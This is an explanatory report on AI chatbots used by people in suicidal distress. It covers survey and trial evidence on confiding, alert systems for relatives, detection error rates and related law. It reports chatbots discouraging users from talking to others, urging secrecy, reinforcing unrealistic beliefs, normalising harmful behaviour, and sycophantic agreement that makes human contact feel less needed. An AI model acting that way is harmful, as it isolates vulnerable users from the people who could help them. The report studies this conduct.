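Several participants said they would want a human in a crisis. One said she would ring her doctor if she were actively suicidal. These answers are hard to weigh because people were mostly imagining a crisis, and the researchers had excluded people with diagnoses such as bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. In the American survey, however, 56.9% said they used AI often or more frequently when in intense distress.

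For *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani and Nguyen (2025) collected 53 first-hand accounts of using AI in a mental health crisis. People wrote that they could not reach a professional or were afraid of burdening others. The researchers also interviewed 16 mental health experts, who thought contact with another person was essential in a crisis. The researchers recommend that a chatbot prepare someone for that contact while steering them away from harming themselves.

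A chatbot could also prolong someone's fear of being a burden. Varadarajan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people overestimated how inconvenient others would find it to help them and underestimated how good helping would make the helpers feel. The widower might learn this about his daughter if he told her about one bad week, but he won't if he always tells the assistant instead. This is only a hypothesis, and the experiments were not about suicidal thoughts or families that react badly.

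### When a chatbot suggests calling someone

The middle view depends on a remark such as "Is there anyone you'd like to tell?" having some effect. Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants what their chatbots had suggested and what they themselves had done during or after the conversations. People whose chatbots had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to have contacted someone they trusted, with an *odds ratio* of 2.00. The odds of something compare the chance that it happens with the chance that it doesn't:

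odds = chance ÷ (1 − chance)

odds ratio = odds with the suggestion ÷ odds without it

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. Suppose 30% of people (a made-up figure) contact someone when the chatbot doesn't suggest it. Their odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. Doubling the odds gives 0.86, or a 46% chance. So an odds ratio of 2 is a sizeable difference, but it doesn't mean twice as many people make contact. The true ratio could plausibly be from 1.34 to 3.49, which in this example would put the figure between 36% and 60%.

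There was no such link for suggestions to seek professional or crisis support. The odds ratio was 0.91 for contacting a trusted person and 1.09 for contacting a professional, and both results are compatible with no effect or a modest one in either direction. This doesn't support companies that count referrals to helplines as evidence of safety. It also doesn't show that helplines are useless, since many of these people already had a therapist and may have learned nothing new from a referral.

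The result for friends and relatives may partly reflect who has friends and relatives to contact. If the widower mentions his daughter, the assistant can suggest ringing her, but it may offer only a helpline number to a man who mentions nobody. The widower is more likely to contact someone whatever the assistant says. Participants were also recalling conversations from up to a year earlier, and those who had rung a friend may have remembered the suggestion better.

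Contacting someone also doesn't necessarily mean telling them about the distress. The widower could take the suggestion, call his daughter and talk for half an hour about her job. She might notice that he sounded flat, which she couldn't tell from a cheerful text, but the survey would count the call even if she didn't.

### How many people a chatbot told to keep quiet

Twenty-nine of the 202 participants (14.4%) said that a chatbot had, at least rarely, discouraged them from talking with other people or professionals, or suggested keeping something secret from them. Most participants (85.1%) said one had suggested contacting a friend, relative or other peer support.

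The study's combined measure of harmful behaviour is much higher, at 54.0%, because it also includes reinforcing an unrealistic belief, which 46.0% had experienced, and encouraging or normalising harmful behaviour, which 28.2% had. Quoting 54.0% as the share of people told to keep quiet would overstate that share almost fourfold.

The combined measure rose with risk, from 44.1% among people without active suicidal thoughts to 66.7% among people with such thoughts and 90.5% among the 21 people who had stayed in a psychiatric hospital in the past year. Varadarajan and colleagues report this pattern only for the three kinds of behaviour together, so it may not hold for discouragement from talking to others alone.

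Of the 29 people, 17 said that a chatbot should not behave this way, six that it should, and six that it depends on the situation. Some may have been thinking of an abusive relative or a gossiping colleague, and not telling such a person can be sensible. The question would cover both that advice and the replies the Raines allege, without separating them. It still gives a rough idea of how often troubled users remember something of this kind, which Liao and colleagues' simulated conversations could not.

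### Who wants a human brought in

Participants also ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The most popular response was to acknowledge what the person had said and then show standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

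To summarise the rankings, the researchers compared three responses that favoured crisis resources or a human with three that favoured continuing the conversation and finding out what the person needed:

preference for escalation = average rank of the three conversational responses − average rank of the other three

The score ranges from −3 to +3. Because 1 is the best rank, a positive score means a preference for resources or a human.

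| Participants | Score |
|---|---|
| No suicidal ideation in the past year | +1.30 |
| Any suicidal ideation in the past year | +0.54 |
| Two or more signs of higher risk | +0.07 |

People at higher risk were therefore close to indifferent to escalation on average, not opposed to it. The score also combines seeing a helpline number with being handed over to a person, which feel very different to someone who fears going into hospital. Still, the pattern somewhat supports Freedenthal's warning that suicidal people would stop confiding in chatbots that report them. People who have never had suicidal thoughts may want a safety measure that deters some of the people it is meant to help. The preferences of people at higher risk don't show what would keep them safe, since someone can resent an intervention that helps them, as the Norwegian woman might have resented the doctor's appointment her son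 arranged.

### Trials of chatbot use and human contact

Surveys can't show what people would do without a chatbot, so researchers have tested this by taking chatbots away. The most recent trial, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, some for two weeks and the others for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked for activity on ChatGPT.

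Participants who stopped using AI for two weeks saw people in person more often than the others did and became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations. This effect was small, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of the group to a point where 54% of people are lonelier. Two weeks after the trial, when participants could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Giving up AI had no clear effect on mood.

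ChatGPT seems to have replaced some of these participants' conversations with other people, but mostly not personal ones. They used it mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Without it, some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. Losing these conversations could still matter to the widower's daughter. If he used to ring her about a confusing bill and now asks an assistant, she has lost a chance to hear how he sounds, even if he never confides in the assistant.

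The trial has some weaknesses. A fifth of participants didn't complete the final survey, and the dropout rate was higher in the one-day group (26%) than in the two-week group (14%). Participants also knew which group they were in, so those who gave up AI for two weeks may have made a point of seeing friends.

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Most of the rest didn't return because they had left the recruitment website. Users who told chatbots more about themselves spent less time with other people in person, though the link was weak (a standardised coefficient of −0.15). The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether users confided in a chatbot before or after they began seeing less of others.

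Researchers have also asked people to start talking to a chatbot, and these trials have found little effect on human contact. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes one in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. Afterward, the two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or in their relationships with people.

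In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report a larger trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some used a version that behaved like a friend, and others used a more distant one. The friendlier version made no detectable difference to loneliness and social connection, but it made people more eager to seek AI companionship in future. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics. Those who discussed personal matters relied on the AI more, scoring 8.6 points higher out of 100 on a measure that included wanting to talk over problems with it between sessions.

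These results don't necessarily conflict with the trial by Zhao and colleagues. Adding a ten-minute chat to someone's day is a much smaller change than taking away a tool they use for many things. Four weeks may also be too short for a person to stop ringing a friend.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 592 people to describe a personal problem and name someone they would normally go to about it. Each person then discussed the problem with a chatbot that either readily agreed with them or stayed neutral. Those who talked to the agreeable chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough, and they expected it to take more effort to make their friend, partner or relative understand.

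Both differences were small. For the feeling of having talked enough, a random person from the agreeable group would score higher than a random person from the neutral group about 57% of the time. Still, replacement might work this way for the widower, who could feel relieved after typing out his week and no longer see much reason to ring his daughter. The researchers didn't check whether people went on to have the conversation. In a separate three-week study of 1,364 people, those with the agreeable chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social contact than those with the neutral one, but spent no less time with others.

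When a chatbot does replace a person, it may also help less. In a two-week experiment with 296 first-year students, reported in *The impact of encouraging utterances by a human partner*, talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness less than talking to another student. However, some people have nobody else to talk to. Some studies also find both benefit and harm in the same group. In *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, feeling supported by chatbots predicted less loneliness later, but also more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness.

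### How to tell replacement from confiding for the first time

A survey taken at one point in time can show whom people have told, but not whom they would have told without a chatbot. If a survey found that 60 of 100 people who had confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot had also told a person, the chatbot could have lowered that number, raised it or made no difference.

| Invented case | Would have told someone without a chatbot | Have told someone | Effect of the chatbot |
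|---|---|---|---|
| No overall effect | 60 | 60 | None |
| Replacement | 75 | 60 | 15 fewer people told someone |
| A step towards telling | 50 | 60 | 10 more people told someone |

Even the first case could hide changes that cancel out. Ten people might tell a chatbot instead of a friend, while ten others tell a friend because a chatbot encouraged them. A survey of current users also leaves out people who tried a chatbot once, found it useless and told a relative instead.

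To separate these cases, researchers would have to know what people intended before they used a chatbot. They could recruit distressed people who don't yet confide in one, and ask whom they had already told and how likely they were to tell each person close to them, as McBride and colleagues did. They would then offer a chatbot to a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone each week whether they had told anybody. If fewer of the people who had expected to tell someone did so in the chatbot group, that would be evidence of replacement. Among those who had expected to tell nobody, the researchers could see how many confided in the chatbot, and whether they were more likely to tell a person later than similar people without one.

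By the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 390 people in each group to detect a fall from 55% to 45% in the share who tell someone. It would need about 39,000 in each to detect the fall from 55% to 54% in the earlier invented example. Some people in the group not given a chatbot would find one themselves, which would make a difference between the groups harder to detect. Blocking access would prevent that, but it could be dangerous for someone who has no other support.

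A safer trial would let everyone keep their chatbot and vary only what it suggests. When users described feeling low, the chatbot would give crisis information to anyone who needed it, and would ask a random half of all these users whether there was someone they would like to tell. This would show whether asking prompts people to speak, or whether the odds ratio of 2.00 merely reflects who already has someone to call. With the user's permission, the researchers could also ask the friend or relative what they had heard, since a father may think he has told his daughter everything when she remembers only that he was a bit tired.

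## Alerting relatives when a chatbot detects danger

The company that runs the widower's assistant could also tell his daughter that he is in danger. Since May 2026, adults who use ChatGPT have been able to name a *trusted contact*, a person OpenAI may notify if it detects a serious risk of suicide. OpenAI and Meta also alert some parents of teenagers, and Meta is building a way to contact emergency services about users of any age. These systems could bring help sooner, but they depend on companies scanning private conversations, and false alarms will sometimes frighten families.

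OpenAI was more cautious at first. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company said its reviewers could refer imminent threats against other people to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases, because ChatGPT conversations are so private. It was considering letting users agree in advance to have ChatGPT contact someone in severe cases.

### How Trusted Contact works

That feature became Trusted Contact. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, set out the steps:

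1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings and gives that person's email address and, ideally, phone number.
2. ChatGPT sends the person an invitation that explains the role. They have a week to accept, and the feature stays off until they do. If they decline, the user can name somebody else.
3. Automated systems look for conversations in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
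4. When the systems find one, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
5. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers think the danger may be serious, ChatGPT sends the contact a short notice by email, text message, WhatsApp or in the app.

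According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*, the contact first reads that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and that the contact should get in touch. The contact can then open a fuller explanation, which mentions suicide but includes no part of the conversation. OpenAI's sample notice also warns that the company's systems may have misread the conversation. It tells contacts that they aren't responsible for keeping the person safe, and that they should call emergency services if they fear immediate danger.

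The warning in the fourth step may matter as much as the notice, because it gives the widower a reason to ring his daughter before she hears from a company. OpenAI also promises that nobody will review the conversation or send a notice unless the user gets a warning, so he wouldn't learn only afterwards that she had been told. But reading that his daughter may be told could also make him close the app.

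Trusted Contact can help the widower only if he has named someone. If he hides his distress to spare his daughter, he has the same reason not to name her, though he might name his brother. Some people have nobody they trust enough to name. Even if he had named his daughter, his remark that he would rather not wake up might not seem serious enough to trigger a notice.

Many users also don't know the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and found no mention of it. When she asked about it in voice mode, ChatGPT suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that the feature doesn't yet work with voice and ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

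Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the company should ideally offer the feature to everyone before an emergency. When Whiteside, the psychologist who read Sophie Rottenberg's chat log, asked people in her peer support groups what would help them, they said they wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly. But these people already knew that talking to others could help. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, expects more reluctance from people who have never told anyone, because they feel like a burden to others. Some of the people who most need a trusted contact may therefore never name one.

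### Alerts to parents

Teenagers don't have the same choice over who hears about a crisis, because ChatGPT alerts a parent whose account is linked to theirs. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says these alerts at first covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity, and that OpenAI has since added eating disorders. Parents can't read the conversations, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. Moon's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tells linked parents when a teenager has broken its rules on violence.

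In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), Meta announced its own alerts for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools, initially in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. An AI system flags conversations with Meta's assistant, and staff check each one before an alert goes out. If they can't tell what the teenager meant, they alert the parent. The company accepts that this will worry some parents without cause. According to Bell's *Meta will now alert parents if teens 'repeatedly' search for self-harm content* (2026), Meta extended its separate alerts about such searches to Facebook in October.

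| System | Who hears | Who chooses them | What may prompt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | One adult | The user | Talk of suicide that suggests serious danger |
| ChatGPT's parental alerts | A linked parent | Whoever links the accounts | Signs of suicide, self-harm, violence or an eating disorder |
| Meta's parental alerts | A supervising parent | Whoever sets up supervision | Signs of suicide or self-harm, even if unclear |
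| Meta's emergency contact (in development) | Emergency services | Nobody | Apparent imminent risk of suicide |

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT's parental alerts between July and September 2026. Its testers created more than a dozen new accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four teenagers who spoke openly about suicide, self-harm or an eating disorder, in conversations lasting from under five minutes to an hour. None of the parents' accounts received an alert.

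The testers also used two older accounts for weeks of wider testing. They sent 1,440 prompts, and psychiatrists had judged in advance that 792 of these called for a crisis resource such as a helpline. Four alerts arrived. The first two came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the other two, sent after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, came within the hour. Neither of the later alerts included the time of the conversation, so a parent couldn't have known whether the danger was an hour old or a week old.

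OpenAI disputes the findings. It told Common Sense Media that alerts work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), a representative said the company needs this time to check that it isn't connecting a teenager to the wrong adult. Once the link is active, OpenAI has committed to notifying parents within an hour. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less than three hours, which could explain why they triggered no alerts, but others had been linked for longer and also triggered none.

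Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on how serious a single one is. If so, the system would be less likely to send an alert about a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework all year and mentions suicide for the first time. But only two accounts produced any alerts, so this explanation is still a guess. One alert could reasonably cover a whole evening's conversation, so four alerts for 792 serious prompts doesn't mean that the system caught one crisis in 200.

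Mental health apps designed for teenagers have responded faster. When Common Sense Media tested them, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes. They have far fewer users than ChatGPT, and their users presumably expect to discuss mental health, so false alarms should be a smaller problem for these apps.

### How often an alert would be right

More than a billion people use ChatGPT each week as of September 2026, according to Common Sense Media. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate of 0.15% still holds, about 1.5 million of them show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Detecting them accurately is difficult because they are such a small share of users. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

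Suppose that a million people use a chatbot in a given week and 1,500 of them are at risk. An imaginary detector catches 90% of those people and wrongly flags only 0.5% of everyone else:

people at risk who are flagged = 1,500 × 90% = 1,350

other people flagged = 998,500 × 0.5% ≈ 4,990

share of flags that are right = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 4,990) ≈ 21%

Only about one flag in five is correct. If every flag triggered a notice, nearly 5,000 families would get an alarming message about someone who wasn't at risk.

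A company could make the detector stricter or have people check its flags. In the table, the stricter detector wrongly flags a tenth as many people but catches only 60% of those at risk. In the last row, reviewers check the original detector's flags and approve 90% of the correct ones and 10% of the incorrect ones.

| Invented system | At risk and reported | Reported by mistake | Share of reports that are right | At risk and missed |
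|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 1,350 | 4,990 | 21% | 150 |
| Stricter detector | 900 | 499 | 64% | 600 |
| Original detector with human review | 1,215 | 499 | 71% | 285 |

Human review prevents as many false alarms as the stricter detector while missing less than half as many people. But reviewers have to read about 6,340 private conversations, most of them from people who aren't at risk. At five minutes each, that takes about 530 hours a week for every million users. In this example, reviewers also wrongly dismiss 135 cases of real danger. Meta's policy of alerting parents in unclear cases reduces such misses but causes more false alarms.

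A false alarm can still be useful. A daughter who gets a notice about her father might drive over to find that he isn't suicidal but hasn't left the house for a week, and be glad she came. But if he had only been asking about a character in a novel, she might take the next notice less seriously.

The absence of a notice could also mislead a trusted contact. If she hears nothing for six months, she may assume that the user is well, but he could just as easily have stopped using ChatGPT or told it nothing. Common Sense Media similarly worries that parents may have too much confidence in alerts that often don't arrive.

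Neither OpenAI nor Meta appears to have published how often its alerts are right, how many relatives respond, or whether anyone is safer as a result. Some counts of referrals to the authorities exist. Meta alerted emergency services more than 19,000 times last year about Facebook and Instagram posts that suggested a credible risk of suicide. Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline for its figure, which seems to be mainly about violence towards others. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. To judge an alert system, outsiders would need to know what the police or relatives found when they arrived.

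### What the law requires

American law mostly requires chatbot companies to direct the user to help. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, contains the state's main rules. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Operators must have a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service such as a helpline. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) lists the same duties in an April summary.

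SB 243 doesn't require companies to notify relatives, and it doesn't address editing messages. If the widower told a chatbot covered by the law that he would rather not wake up, it would probably have to show him a helpline number. It could then write "All well here!" to his daughter without breaking this law. The law probably doesn't cover a rewriting button in an email program, because the button doesn't sustain a relationship with anyone and the law exempts bots used only for productivity.

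Anyone injured because a company breaks the law can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. These reports won't show whether users contacted the service or told their family.

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. It doesn't require them to tell the user's family either.

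California added more rules in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the laws described in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (Wiener, 2026). They include limits on chatbot sessions, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). Since these laws are meant to protect children, they are unlikely to change much for a man of 74. SB 243 does not require OpenAI to keep offering Trusted Contact.

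### Arguments for and against alerts

The strongest reason to alert a relative is that a relative can check on the user in person, which a chatbot can't do. A working alert might have led Adam Raine's parents to ask him about the messages that OpenAI's systems allegedly flagged. An alert wouldn't have told Sophie's parents about her plan, since alerts leave out details, but it might have made them less sure that they didn't need to worry.

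Privacy is one objection, because strangers may read what a person has told nobody else. Trusted Contact largely answers it for adults. The user agrees in advance, learns when a review may happen, and can remove the contact at any time. The contact learns only the general reason for the alert. Users can also choose a contact while they are well, and so decide what should happen if they get worse. This respects the widower's judgement more than a notice he never agreed to. Teenagers have less control over parental alerts, and adults would have none over Meta's planned calls to emergency services.

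Some families aren't safe to alert. One of the four fictional teenagers in the Common Sense Media test was a 14-year-old whose mother had died and whose father was abusive. She told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. The testers counted the lack of an alert as a failure, but an alert to that father could have put her in more danger. OpenAI's identity checks might stop a stranger from posing as her parent, but they can't show whether her real parent is violent. A better system would let her name an aunt or a school counsellor as the person to alert. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring something like this for teenagers, but "with parental oversight", which might defeat the purpose in her case.

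Police can make a crisis worse too. A visit from an officer may bring help within minutes, but it may also end in a forced hospital stay, which many people fear. Defenders of emergency calls reply that nobody should wait for consent when a person may die within the hour. That argument is persuasive when the danger is real and immediate, but much less so if four in five flags are wrong. Trusted Contact does not send police directly, but a frightened relative who lives far away may still call them. The notice includes advice to do so if the relative fears immediate danger.

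Alerts could also stop people from confiding. Freedenthal gave the same warning about reporting to the police and others. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people at higher risk were on average nearly indifferent to escalation, so some might accept an alert and others would probably stop confiding. The danger seems smallest with an optional system, because people who dislike the idea can leave it off. But someone who hears that "ChatGPT tells your family" may not know that it does so only with the user's permission.

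Nobody has measured this effect either. OpenAI could compare how often people mention suicidal thoughts before and after they add a trusted contact, but those who add one probably differ from those who don't. It would learn more by prominently offering the feature to a random half of users and comparing the two halves. If fewer people in the half offered it mentioned suicidal thoughts, some would probably be staying silent, though a few might have told their contact instead.

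### Whether a request to hide distress is a warning sign

When the widower asks for a cheerful message "so that she will not worry", he reveals that he has something to hide from his daughter. Should a company count this as evidence of danger? OpenAI already interprets some requests in light of what came before. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that an ordinary request can mean something very different after earlier signs of distress. ChatGPT can now draw on *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier conversations, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

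In OpenAI's own tests on difficult cases, these changes increased safe responses about suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. So if the widower confides in ChatGPT on Monday and asks it for his cheerful message on Thursday, it might connect the two. OpenAI hasn't said that a request to reassure a relative counts as a sign of danger, and its tests measured ChatGPT's replies, not its notices to relatives.

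How much such a request should count depends on how much more often people at risk make it:

new odds of danger = old odds × (share of people at risk who ask ÷ share of other people who ask)

Suppose that 60% of people at risk ask for reassuring messages, and so do 20% of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. The request would then triple the odds that a user is at risk. If the company knows nothing else about the user, the chance rises from 0.15% to about 0.45%. More than 99 in 100 alerts based on the request alone would therefore report people who are not at risk, such as considerate parents.

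The request matters more when there are other signs of danger. If the chance of serious danger was already 20% because of an earlier remark, tripling the odds would raise it to 43%, which could be enough to send the conversation to a reviewer. But this calculation assumes that the request adds new information, and it may not. If a man has just said he would rather not wake up, the fact that he also wants to spare his daughter may not make it any more likely that he is in danger.

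The request also suggests that his daughter doesn't know, so a notice would be more useful to her but more clearly against his wishes. If he chose her as his trusted contact, he has already agreed that a serious danger should outweigh those wishes. If he didn't, treating his request as a reason to alert her would punish him for explaining why he wanted the message, and he might leave out the reason next time.

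When a man asks for help hiding his distress, it makes more sense for the assistant to use the request to decide what to ask him than to alert his relatives. If it asks whether he is thinking of ending his life and he is only lonely, he can say no and carry on with his message. If he says he has a plan, reviewers have a far better reason to notify someone than his request gave them.
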